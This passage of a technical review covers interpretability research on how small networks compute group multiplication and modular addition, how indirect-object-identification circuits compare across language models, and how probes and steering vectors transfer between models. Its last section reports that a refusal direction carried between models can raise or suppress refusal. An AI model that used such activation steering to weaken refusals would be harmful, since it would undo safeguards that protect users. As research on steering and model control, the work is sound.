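Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, with 128 networks for S5 and 100 for S6 (the reorderings of six objects), but came to a different conclusion. In their account, a neuron might help to check whether the combined reordering puts object 5 in first place. The neuron receives one number from each input, and the two numbers cancel if and only if it does. With 25 such checks, one for each object and place, the network can identify any reordering of five objects. The reorderings that put object 5 in first place form a coset, one of the equal-sized blocks into which a group can be divided.

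Stander and colleagues found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, except in the even-or-odd case. The logits do correlate with the traces, but they would also correlate if the network were counting shared cosets. To test between the two explanations, the researchers replaced ReLU with the absolute value. If the network counts cosets, this should help, because a ReLU neuron discards the information in negative values. The loss fell and accuracy reached 100 percent, which the matrix explanation does not predict.

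Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained another 100 S5 networks and found that every one had the properties that both earlier explanations rely on. They proposed a stricter description that also specifies how the neurons work together. They then compared the explanations by how much accuracy each could guarantee. To do this, they used an explanation to build an idealised version of a network and calculated how far the real network's logits could be from the idealised ones. If the idealised network's logit for the right answer exceeds every other logit by more than this distance, the real network must also get it right.

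The coset explanation gave no accuracy guarantee for any of the 100 networks. The stricter description guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. It gave no guarantee for roughly half of the networks, many of which departed from the description in ways the researchers could identify. The lack of a guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, because Wu and colleagues may have made the calculation too pessimistic. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset explanation can't fit, and the results went in the same direction, so passing those tests was weak evidence for the coset explanation.

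The stricter description also explains why one of the two four-by-four representations is much more common. A complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common one and 100 for the other. Across the representations, the fewer neurons this circuit needs, the more often Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned the representation. With this more exact account of the mechanism, researchers could partly predict a choice that had looked arbitrary.

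### The approximate Chinese remainder algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clock and pizza are two versions of one algorithm. The argument starts from the Chinese remainder theorem. Among the numbers from 0 to 90, those that leave remainder 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that leave remainder 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Each list is a coset, and only 10 is on both. The theorem guarantees exactly one shared number because 91 is 7 × 13, and 7 and 13 have no common divisor above 1.

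In modular arithmetic, a coset is a set of numbers that all leave the same remainder when divided by a factor of the modulus. A neuron whose response rises and falls in a wave can pick out a coset if its frequency shares a factor with the modulus. McCracken and colleagues originally expected networks to use these frequencies. Many networks learned only one of them, alongside frequencies that matched no exact coset, and all the neurons behaved much alike. The researchers therefore broadened the idea to approximate cosets, which are runs of numbers separated by a fixed step. In their account, each frequency narrows the answer to an approximate coset, and the network combines several frequencies to find where these cosets overlap.

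They tested multilayer perceptrons and transformers with fixed or learned attention, each with one to four layers. They then replaced the neurons with waves fitted to them. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent across much of the range of training settings they tried, with ten seeds per setting. In the first layer, one wave for each input was enough. Later transformer layers also needed waves in the sum *a* + *b*, which is the quantity a clock computes.

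Their account also predicts how the number of frequencies grows with the modulus *n*. If a network picks *m* frequencies at random, then with probability at least *ρ* the right answer beats every wrong one by more than *δm*, provided that

$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

With *ρ* = 0.5 and *δ* ≈ 0.16, this reduces to *m* > ln *n*, or about 4.5 frequencies for a modulus of 91. Requiring a probability of 0.95 raises that to 6.8. The derivation uses approximations, and the exact number depends on these choices, but it grows slowly with the modulus whichever choices are made. Between moduli of 59 and 4,999, ln *n* only doubles, from 4.1 to 8.5.

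Logarithmic curves closely fitted the observed counts for moduli up to 4,999 in perceptrons and 4,013 in transformers. But the researchers changed the learning rate and other settings along with the modulus, so the growth may not be due to the modulus alone. Perceptrons with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings are a known exception, using about *n*/2 frequencies, or 45 for a modulus of 91. McCracken and colleagues exclude these networks from the prediction and say they don't know why learned embeddings make such a difference. They developed the account while examining the networks, so most of these comparisons were made after the fact.

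### Whether any network uses the clock

In December 2025, an overlapping team, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, reported a further test in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published and plotted the inputs to its ReLU neurons at one frequency. A clock should produce a circle, but they found a filled disc almost identical to the one in the pizza network.

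If each neuron adds one wave for *a* and one for *b*, the result is provably a disc when the two waves are aligned and the surface of a doughnut when they are independent. A clock's circle is impossible under these conditions. In an experiment, 703 networks of each of four architectures were trained on addition modulo 59, and the input pair that activated each neuron most was recorded. On a statistical measure of distance, networks with fixed and learned attention differed by 0.034, while the two kinds of perceptron differed by 0.289. The perceptron that receives the two embeddings side by side produces the doughnut, and the other three architectures mostly produce discs.

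Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". Their appendix suggests this is too strong. The difference between networks with fixed and learned attention is small but statistically significant, and some neurons in the learned-attention networks also carry a wave in *a* + *b*. On Zhong and colleagues' measure of how the logits respond to each input, the distance between the two groups is 0.775. One of the appendix's tables labels this a very strong difference, while the text beside it calls the distance small. The two kinds of network apparently differ in degree, and Zhong and colleagues drew the line between them too sharply. How similar the networks look also depends on which axis of correspondence a researcher uses, since their neurons' inputs are nearly alike but their logits are less so.

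### What the unified account rules out

A less specific description of a network will fit more networks, but it gives researchers fewer ways to find out that it is wrong. In Wu and colleagues' study, the looser descriptions fitted all 100 networks but couldn't guarantee anything about their accuracy. The stricter description gave strong guarantees about accuracy and fitted about half of the networks.

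The claim that neurons activate only on approximate cosets is very loose. A neuron that follows a single wave is active for part of each cycle, so its active inputs always form an unbroken run when the numbers are listed in the right order. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in their proof that every such wave satisfies the theorem. Researchers who already know that neurons respond in waves therefore learn nothing more from the claim.

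The researchers' treatment of exact cosets has a similar problem. With a modulus of 66, networks learned frequencies that share a factor with the modulus more often than others, which the researchers call strong evidence for their account. They say the same about finding no such preference across 100,000 seeds with a modulus of 91. Neither result can be strong evidence if the opposite result would have counted equally in the account's favour.

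Other parts of the account could still fail. Suppose someone trains a new one-layer transformer with learned embeddings and learned attention on addition modulo 101.

| Forecast | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Clock: the correct logit doesn't depend on the difference between the inputs | The logit falls as the inputs move apart on the circle |
| Disc: the inputs to neurons of one frequency fill a disc | They form a circle or a doughnut |
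| Few frequencies: the network uses between 3 and 7 | It uses about 50, or only one |
| Approximate cosets: every neuron is active on one | Almost nothing, if the neurons respond in waves |

The forecast about frequencies is risky because the task doesn't require a particular number of them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that, for odd prime moduli, a wide enough network with random phases almost certainly adds correctly whatever nonzero frequencies it has, even if every neuron has the same one. If networks keep learning a handful, the cause must lie in how they train. The disc forecast is risky too, and it shows that a unified account of several architectures can still rule something out, in this case the clock.

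None of these forecasts extends safely to language models. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, uses a single base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays and hours. Someone who had studied small networks might instead expect it to add months on a circle of twelve and weekdays on a circle of seven. A network that learns only one modulus has no other kinds of addition to share a mechanism with.

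## Circuits across model sizes, families and architectures

The best-known circuit in a language model chooses a name to finish a sentence. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, does it. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, with an average gap of 3.56.

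One way to solve the task is to list the names, cross out any that appear twice, and answer with the remaining one. Wang and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 small does roughly this with 26 heads of seven types.

| Type of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | Records, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | Attends from the second "John" to the first and passes on its position |
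| Induction | Attends from the second "John" to the word after the first, and also passes on the position |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | Picks up this signal at the end of the sentence and steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Attends to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | Also attends to "Mary", but lowers its logit |
| Backup name mover | Takes over if the name movers stop working |

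The researchers found the heads by working backwards from the output using path patching. They replaced what one head sends to another with what it would have sent for a sentence with three unrelated names, then measured how far the gap between the logits fell. When they ablated every head outside the circuit, the 26 heads in it kept 87 percent of the gap. The explanation is still incomplete. A computer search found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. When the researchers removed all three name movers at once, the gap fell by only 5 percent because the backup heads took over.

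All of this concerns one model, which Wang and colleagues compared to a model organism in biology. They expected much of what they found to appear in other models too. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, they again found a small set of heads that directly affect the answer, but not all of these heads attended to the two names.

### Induction heads in larger models and other families

Of the seven types, induction heads have been studied across models the longest. Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that these heads form after roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens of training in models of every size they examined. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) repeated the measurement on the Pythia models and found that induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens in most of them.

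Pythia allows a rough check of the formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to small models to predict when induction heads form. Pythia models train on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, for which the formula gives about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. The heads actually formed more than twice as late. Some of the difference may come from the threshold each study uses to identify an induction head, but a forecast based on the formula would have been much too early.

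Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, looked for induction heads in three models from different training pipelines. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different text. OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has 64 small MLPs ("experts"), but each token passes through only eight of them, so the model uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters at a time. Xu gave each model 2,000 sequences of random tokens in which one pair, A B, appears once and A appears again at the end, so the correct next token is B. Three heads in Pythia, three in OLMo and four in OLMoE attended to B at least 50 times as strongly as a head that spread its attention evenly would.

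Ablating these induction heads cut the share of right answers from 4.05 to 0.25 percent in Pythia, from 1.00 to 0.05 percent in OLMo and from 4.80 percent to zero in OLMoE. Ablating the previous-token heads had about the same effect in all three models, as expected if they feed the induction heads. But the models did poorly on this test even before ablation, and the control results in Pythia varied widely. When Xu ablated a larger set of 11 heads in Pythia and compared it with random sets from the same layers, the random sets left accuracy between 0.65 and 36 percent. Some of them lowered accuracy nearly as much as the induction heads did, and one raised it to nearly nine times its starting value. In OLMo, ablating random sets always left accuracy near its starting value, so the OLMo result is more convincing, even though it rests on about 20 right answers.

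These replications in new models went well. Another transformer of this kind will probably have only a handful of induction heads that matter much. Model size is a poor guide to the number, since Pythia-410M had 11 by the same threshold, more than the larger Pythia-1B.

### One algorithm across the Pythia models

Tigges and colleagues examined the whole IOI circuit and the circuits for three other tasks: choosing a pronoun that fits a name, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and completing a span of years with a later year. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at snapshots saved during training on 300 billion tokens. For each snapshot, they used an automatic method to estimate how much each connection between components contributed to the answer, then kept the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80 percent of the model's performance.

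Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160m, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at 30 billion. Late in training, the model's main successor head, which turns "Thursday" into "Friday", weakened just as a head six layers later began performing the same function. The model's performance hardly changed.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, the researchers worked out the IOI circuit in the finished Pythia-160m and turned its three steps into percentages:

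- the share of all heads' direct effect on the answer that comes from name movers and copy-suppression heads (which lower the logit of a word that has already appeared)
- the share of the effect on the name movers that comes from S-inhibition heads
- the share of the effect on the S-inhibition heads that comes from induction and duplicate-token heads

The first stayed above 70 percent and the other two stayed mostly above 50 percent, both throughout training and in the larger models. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, never learned the task.

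The circuits differed in some details. Pythia-160m used no duplicate-token heads, while the larger models did. Copy-suppression heads helped the Pythia models by making the wrong name less likely, but in GPT-2 small they make the right name less likely. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components, with a correlation of 0.72 for IOI.

This too is replication, and fairly strict, because the researchers took the percentages from one model and applied them unchanged to others. But their rules for assigning a head to a type were lenient. A head that affected the S-inhibition heads counted as an induction or duplicate-token head if its score was merely above average, after the researchers looked at its attention pattern. Tigges and colleagues also give no chance baseline for the percentages, such as the share that the same number of randomly chosen heads would account for. Their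 evidence comes from one family, whose models have nearly the same design and learned from the same text, and they say they can't tell whether their findings extend further.

### Four tasks in three families

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, June 2026) extends the question to other model families. It covers Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B on four tasks: IOI, comparing years, continuing a series such as the days of the week, and variable binding. The variable binding task uses prompts like "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in", where the correct answer is "Paris".

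For each task, Xu selected heads by where they attend. The IOI heads formed four groups: previous-token heads, induction heads, heads that attend from the end of the sentence to the right name, and heads that attend from the end of the sentence to the subject. Xu ablated one group at a time and measured the drop in accuracy (the share of prompts on which the model's top prediction is the right word). For many of the groups, Xu also ablated ten random sets, each with the same number of heads from the same layers.

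The table gives the group with the largest effect in each of the 12 cells and the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Previous-token heads, −82 | Subject-attending heads, −32 | Name-attending heads, −18 |
| Later year | Heads that attend to the start year, −69 | Same type, −1 | Previous-token heads, −6 |
| Next in series | Heads selected for attending to the current item, −38 | Same type, −81 | Previous-token heads, −58 |
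| Variable binding | No clear group | Previous-token heads, −32 | Previous-token heads, −38 |

On IOI, all three models preferred the right name to the wrong one on nearly every prompt, but a different group mattered most in each. Xu reports that no two of the 12 cells share a main group with a comparable effect size, and concludes that researchers should work out the circuit separately in each model. On this view, a task has no single circuit across families.

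The claim about the 12 cells is too strong. Xu never defines "comparable", and on variable binding OLMo and OLMoE both depend most on previous-token heads. OLMo's accuracy falls 32 points from 79 percent and OLMoE's falls 38 points from 91 percent, so each loses about 41 percent of its starting accuracy, a close match for two different models.

The controls also vary in quality. Removing random heads lowered OLMo's IOI score by 6.6 points (standard deviation 9.3), compared with 32 for the subject-attending heads. In OLMoE, removing random heads lowered the score by 0.5 points (standard deviation 5.1), compared with 18 for the name-attending heads. Both effects are well outside the usual range of the random sets. OLMo's 81-point drop on the series task is much less impressive, because removing random sets from the same layer lowered the score by 57.5 points. All five heads are in the first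 layer, where removing almost anything does harm.

The table of ten-draw controls omits all the previous-token results, including the largest IOI effect, Pythia's 82 points. General damage is still an unlikely explanation, because removing the same heads left Pythia's accuracy on comparing years unchanged and lowered its accuracy on variable binding by only 6 points.

In Pythia, the five heads that Xu's rule selected for variable binding were making the model worse, and ablating them raised its accuracy from 49 to 86 percent. Four of the five mostly attend to the first token of the text, as many heads do when no other token is relevant. When Xu excluded such heads and selected again, ablating the new set lowered accuracy by 16 points, as one would expect of a real circuit. But this repair worked only in Pythia. In OLMo, the excluded heads were the ones the model used, and ablating their replacements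 lowered accuracy by less than one point. In OLMoE, ablating the replacements slightly raised accuracy. A rule for finding circuits that was adjusted on one model can therefore fail on another, even on the same task.

### How far the two studies disagree

Both studies cover Pythia models of about this size, and their results there are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. When Xu ablated Pythia's name-attending and subject-attending heads together, IOI accuracy fell from 90 to 38 percent and the model slightly favored the wrong name. So the late heads that Tigges and colleagues describe do matter in Pythia 1B. In GPT-2 small, previous-token heads feed into the induction heads, which feed into the S-inhibition heads, so removing previous-token heads could cause a large loss in the same circuit. Ablating Pythia's induction heads lowered IOI accuracy by only one point, which is evidence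 against this reading. But that ablation may have been incomplete, because Xu's threshold selected three induction heads and Xu's earlier paper found about six in Pythia 1B.

The two studies use "the same circuit" in different senses. Tigges and colleagues ask whether heads of the known types, connected in the known order, account for most of the effect. Xu asks which group causes the most damage when removed. A model can pass the first test regardless of which group that is.

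The second test would also give the wrong result for the original model, GPT-2 small. Xu describes it as the model in which name movers come first, but removing all of its name movers reduces the logit gap by only 5 percent. Name movers would hardly matter in GPT-2 small by the standard Xu applies to the other three models. Path patching reveals them because it measures their direct effect on the output, before any backup head can compensate.

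Another problem is that Xu's rule selects heads by attention alone, so it doesn't distinguish name movers from negative name movers, which both attend to "Mary". Removing a group that contains both types may have little effect. That could be why ablating Pythia's name-attending heads *raised* accuracy by 7 points, but the increase may also be chance, since ablating random sets of heads raised accuracy by 2.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4.0. Wang and colleagues separated the two types with a copying test, which checks whether a head raises or lowers the logit of the name it attends to. Tigges and colleagues ran this test on the Pythia models, and it would be easy to add to Xu's method.

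The choice of score also matters, most of all for OLMoE. That model ranks the right name above the other on 99.6 percent of IOI prompts, but its accuracy is only 58.6 percent because it often ranks some other word, such as "the", above both names. Anything that makes it more likely to produce a name will raise its accuracy, which may be why ablating its previous-token heads added 26 points. Wang and colleagues, and Tigges and colleagues, instead used the gap between the two names' logits. Ablating OLMoE's subject-attending heads shrank this gap from 3.95 to 0.95 but barely changed accuracy. OLMo and OLMoE look much more alike on IOI when measured by this gap.

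Xu's results show that the most important group of heads differs between models, contrary to what many people would have forecast from GPT-2 small. A new model that solves IOI could still have heads of most of the known types, but nobody has tested this weaker forecast with path patching and a copying test outside the GPT-2 and Pythia families.

### A GPT-2 that fails the task

Xu also reports that GPT-2 small can't do IOI. In Xu's test, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one on only 57 percent of prompts, where guessing would give 50 percent, and the right name was its top prediction on 13 percent. Wang and colleagues found that it ranked the right name higher on 99.3 percent of prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 percent accuracy for GPT-2 small, presumably for the top prediction. Slight differences in the prompts can't explain gaps this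 large.

Xu probably tested a different network. The June paper doesn't give the source of the model's weights, but the model listed as "GPT-2 124M" in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* is nanoGPT, a reproduction with GPT-2 small's architecture, trained on a different dataset, FineWeb. If Xu used it again, the 57 percent figure applies to that model, and the statement that GPT-2 small fails IOI is wrong.

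The mistake doesn't affect the 12 cells, since all three models in them solve the task. It does undermine Xu's remark that models of this kind first become able to do IOI at around 1 billion parameters, which the smaller Pythia models also contradict. More importantly, Xu believed there was nothing to learn from running the method on GPT-2 small. Researchers know that model's IOI circuit in detail, and no other model's, so the run would have shown whether the method recovers a known answer. Until someone runs that check, it is hard to say how much of the disagreement between Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE comes from the models and how much from the method.

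Xu also had only one training run of each model, so seeds could account for some of the differences. In the earlier paper, Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model from six seeds on children's stories mixed with a retrieval task ("The secret code is ..."). All six models learned the task, but they used different heads. One model relied on four heads in the first layer, and ablating them cut its accuracy from 84 to 15 percent. For the other five, Xu's method picked out heads in the last three of the eight layers. If changing the seed can move a circuit from the first layer to the last three, it might also change which type of head matters most. The nine seeds of Pythia-410M that Trott used would be a good test, because models of that size already solve IOI.

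### Circuits in models without attention

Mamba has no attention, so a forecast about name mover heads makes no sense for it. Mamba models are recurrent, and at each token a gate determines how much of their running summary to overwrite. In 2024, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso extended IOI analysis to Mamba by adapting an automatic circuit-finding method. A forecaster can still predict functions in such a model, for example that some component will carry "Mary" to the end of the sentence, or that some component will register the repeated "John". Of the five axes of correspondence, those that refer to particular heads don't apply.

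Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, found a different obstacle in Mamba-2, a later version in which groups of channels, again called heads, share one gate. They studied a simple behaviour in which the gate opens unusually wide at boundary tokens, such as the start of a text or a line break. They used a probe to find heads whose gates respond specifically to the start of the text, and ablated them. They then selected a second set, the heads with the highest activation. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, each set had 254 heads, and only 13 were in both.

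Ablating either set made the model worse at predicting the tokens just after the start of a text. The first set increased the loss by 1.70 more than random sets of the same size did, and the second by 2.40 more. The gap between the two sets was wider in a model with 1.3 billion parameters, where the figures were 0.81 and 3.22.

To test whether Mamba-2 has two separate circuits for the same job, Jiang and Zhang ablated only the heads that the two sets don't share.

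| Model and target | First set without shared heads | Second set without shared heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, start of text | −1.11 | +2.01 |
| 1.3B, line breaks | −1.29 | +3.53 |
| 2.7B, start of text | +0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, line breaks | +6.58 | +1.68 |

A negative number means the ablation did less harm than removing random heads. Both remainders do real harm in only one of the four rows. In the third row, nearly all of the second set's effect comes from the 13 shared heads. So the evidence for two independent circuits is weak. The experiment does show that the heads a probe finds first are not the only ones that matter, and that another reasonable rule can pick a set with a larger effect.

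The probe was also a poor guide to how the heads work. It reads the signal that controls the gate, but disturbing that signal in the selected heads changed the loss by at most 0.16, while suppressing the heads' output raised it by between 1.5 and 7.3. Without the heads, the larger model's success at retrieving a fact from a 1,024-token text also fell from 30 out of 30 trials to none.

One of Jiang and Zhang's preregistered predictions was that at least three of four existing measures of the behaviour would select largely the same heads as their probe, with an overlap above 0.4. The overlap was only 0.07 to 0.15, and chance would give about 0.05. If four measures of one behaviour select mostly different heads in a single model, anyone making a forecast about a second model has to specify which measure they will use.

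The researchers suspect that the shared gate causes the problem, because they did not see it in the original Mamba, where every channel has its own gate. Four Pythia models also lacked the large group of heads that respond to two kinds of boundary in Mamba-2. The researchers predict the same problem in any architecture that controls its components more coarsely than it computes with them. This prediction is useful because it also implies where the problem should be absent. However, the models differ in ways other than their gates, and the Pythia comparison didn't include the test with a second, rival set of heads.

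### Retraining a model for diffusion

A circuit can also change when developers retrain a model to generate text differently. Ordinary language models write from left to right, while a masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds, using the text on both sides. Training a diffusion model from scratch is expensive, so developers often convert an ordinary model instead. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compared two 7-billion-parameter models before and after conversion. Qwen2.5 became Dream, and LLaMA-2 became DiffuLLaMA.

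They used IOI, the comparison of years, and two tasks that require looking ahead. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers into a sum that reaches a target, and in semantic infilling it supplies a missing middle passage. For each task, they took 500 examples that both versions of a model solved, estimated how much every connection contributed, and kept the top 1,000 in each version. The table shows how far the circuit's average depth moved and roughly how many of these connections the two versions share, converted from the paper's overlap scores.

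| Task | Shared, Qwen to Dream | Shared, LLaMA to DiffuLLaMA | Change in average layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 320 | 160 | +2.9 and +1.6 |
| Later year | 450 | 100 | −4.3 and −5.6 |
| Countdown | 16 | 60 | −11.7 and −11.8 |
| Semantic infilling | 370 | 35 | −9.9 and −9.2 |

On IOI, ablating the connections that the versions share cut accuracy to 28 percent, while ablating the same number of unshared connections left it at 92 percent. On Countdown, the computation moved from around layer 17 to around layer 5 and used almost entirely different connections. Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves the old circuits for tasks that can be solved from the earlier text, and reorganises them for tasks that depend on the whole sequence.

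The depths fit this conclusion well in both pairs, but the connections fit it less well because Qwen and Dream share more of them on semantic infilling than on IOI. "Preserves" is also too strong a word for IOI, where between two thirds and five sixths of the top connections changed. A prediction that an IOI circuit would survive conversion would be correct for its most important part but not for most of the rest.

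This after-the-fact comparison can't show that diffusion caused the changes, because conversion also involves new data and much further training. In Xu's earlier paper, the reproduction of GPT-2 small was trained further as an ordinary model on a different collection of web text, and the same five induction heads passed the threshold before and after. This suggests that new text alone needn't rearrange a circuit, though that model is much smaller and the extra training was short. A better control would be to train Qwen2.5 further on Dream's data without converting it.

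### A prediction for mixture-of-experts models

The most testable idea from the 12 cells concerns OLMoE, where previous-token heads had the largest effect on every task except IOI. Xu proposes that mixture-of-experts models of this size base their circuits on previous-token heads unless the task requires another attention pattern, as IOI does because the model must copy a name. Xu suggests that these models need a stable way to move information between positions because they send each token through only a few experts, and that previous-token heads provide one.

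Xu derives predictions from this but has not tested them. In other mixture-of-experts models, such as Mixtral 8x7B and DBRX, previous-token heads should matter most on the year-comparison, series and variable-binding tasks, while another group of heads should matter most on IOI. A mixture-of-experts model trained on Pythia's data should also show this pattern, and ordinary models should not show it consistently. The hypothesis would be wrong if another mixture-of-experts model relied mainly on task-specific heads in several of these tasks.

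The prediction is fairly risky, which counts in its favor. In the two ordinary models, previous-token heads led in only one of the six model-task pairs, so it would be hard to attribute to luck if they led on all three tasks in a new model. The evidence behind the prediction is weaker than "three of four tasks" suggests. On the comparison of years, ablating OLMoE's previous-token heads changed the outcome on about 30 of 500 prompts, compared with about 23 for the task-specific heads. Ablating the task-specific heads did slightly more damage when measured by logits. The groups also differed in size, with eight previous-token heads and five task-specific ones. The other two tasks are clear cases, but in one of them, variable binding, the ordinary model OLMo behaves the same way.

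The wording also leaves two ways to explain away a failure. Xu limits the hypothesis to models that use about 1 billion parameters per token, so a defender could say it never covered Mixtral, which uses about 13 billion, or DBRX, which uses about 36 billion. A defender could also respond to a failure on any task by arguing that the task called for a different attention pattern. Anyone who registers the prediction would first have to settle both points, the number of heads in each group, and whether accuracy or the logit gap decides the result.

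## Carrying probes and steering directions from one model to another

Researchers looking for a known circuit in a second model have to find the circuit's attention heads from scratch. But a probe or steering direction is a vector, so they can try to convert it for use in the second model. If the converted vector still works, the two models have something in common, though it is harder to identify what they share.

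### Fitting a map between two models

A vector can't simply be copied across, because the models have different coordinates and usually different numbers of them. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) describes learning a linear map from a small model's activations to a larger model's and sending steering vectors through it. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, used the same idea to move three tools between 11 models. Their method has five steps:

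1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through a source model and a target model. Record the activations at each prompt's last token, normally at the same relative depth in both.
2. Fit a map that predicts the target's activations from the source's.
3. Find a direction in the source from labelled examples, such as its average activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones.
4. Multiply that direction by the map, which gives a direction in the target.
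5. Use the result in the target, and compare it with the target's own direction and with random ones.

The map in step 2 is a ridge regression. With the source's activations in a table $X_c$ and the target's in $Y_c$, one row per prompt and each column's average subtracted, it is

$$W=\left(X_c^{\top}X_c+\lambda I\right)^{-1}X_c^{\top}Y_c$$

This is ordinary least squares with a penalty *λ* on large weights, which stops the map from fitting noise when activations have thousands of coordinates. The map can stretch or shrink directions and connect models of different widths, unlike the rotations that McCann fitted between seeds.

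The 11 models come from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families and have between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Each can be the source for any of the others, which makes 110 ordered pairs. Adding the refusal direction to a model's activations makes the model decline harmless requests. The correctness direction scores each option in a multiple-choice question to pick an answer, and the sentiment probe separates positive from negative reviews. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the main experiments on the same models with five seeds, which changed only the sampled prompts and the random controls.

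### How much of the effect carries over

They measured success as recovery, the carried tool's effect divided by the effect of the target's own tool, with both measured from a baseline:

$$R=\frac{E_{\text{carried}}-E_0}{E_{\text{native}}-E_0}$$

In one run at a fixed steering strength, for example, the target models refused an average of 2 percent of harmless prompts without steering, 66 percent when steered with their own refusal directions, and 45 percent when steered with directions carried through a map fitted on ordinary questions. Recovery is therefore (45 − 2)/(66 − 2), or 67 percent. The main figure for this map is lower, 54 percent, because the researchers calculated recovery for each pair of models at a steering strength suited to the target, then averaged the results.

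The table shows how much the result depends on the prompts used to fit the map. The first three numeric columns give recovery, and the last gives accuracy. Guessing would score 50 percent accuracy, and the targets' own probes averaged 89.5 percent. ARC contains school science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
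|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions from nine domains | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions plus similar task prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Ordinary questions plus task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |

The task prompts for refusal are harmful and harmless requests. Those for correctness are questions with candidate answers, and those for sentiment are reviews. For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests were enough to recover 102 percent of the effect. Of 500 runs with that many prompts, 97 percent recovered at least 80 percent, and the weakest recovered 44 percent.

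A random source direction passed through the ordinary-question map recovered none of the refusal effect, left the sentiment probe at chance, and scored −149 percent on ARC. A score of zero on ARC means matching the accuracy the model reaches by choosing the answer it assigns the highest probability, so a tool that picks at random scores far below zero.

Differences in model size mattered little for refusal. With task prompts in the map, the direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model recovered 101 percent in a 70-billion-parameter one, and the reverse transfer recovered 96 percent. *VERS* (2026) similarly reports that a direction from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model shortened the reasoning of Qwen3 models with up to 235 billion parameters. However, the steering strength had to suit each model.

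Steering strength can distort a ratio like recovery. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compared the effect of steering a model in chat with the effect of steering the same model as an agent. In each of five cases, the ratio of the two effects was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. Armstrong and colleagues partly guard against this by also measuring recovery over the whole range of strengths, in one run. Recovery was 67 percent for ordinary questions and 95 percent with task prompts, so the maps do differ, but by less than the figures of 54 and 102 percent suggest.

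The refusal prompts are also not strictly unlabelled, since someone has to choose 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. The same 32 prompts were enough to build a refusal direction directly in the target model, with 97 percent recovery, so carrying the direction across saved no labelling.

It did for the other two tools. The carried ARC direction was about as good as one built from 25 labelled questions in the target model. A sentiment probe carried through a map that included 10 unlabelled reviews was 9 points more accurate than a probe built from 10 labelled reviews.

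### The coverage score

A regression can learn where a direction goes only if the prompts vary along it. Suppose every prompt used to fit the map is a school mathematics problem. The source's activations will hardly vary along the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, and the penalty then shrinks that direction almost to nothing in the target. Armstrong and colleagues measure how much of a direction *δ* survives:

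$$c=\frac{\lVert \delta S\rVert}{\lVert \delta\rVert},\qquad S=\left(X_c^{\top}X_c+\lambda I\right)^{-1}X_c^{\top}X_c$$

The coverage score *c* runs from 0 to 1. If *s* is the total squared variation of the prompts along one of the data's main directions, *S* multiplies the component of *δ* along that direction by *s*/(*s* + *λ*). For example, *δ* might have length 1, with a component of 0.6 along a direction where *s* is 99 times *λ* and a component of 0.8 along a direction where the prompts don't vary. *S* reduces the first component to 0.594 and the second to 0, so the coverage is about 0.59.

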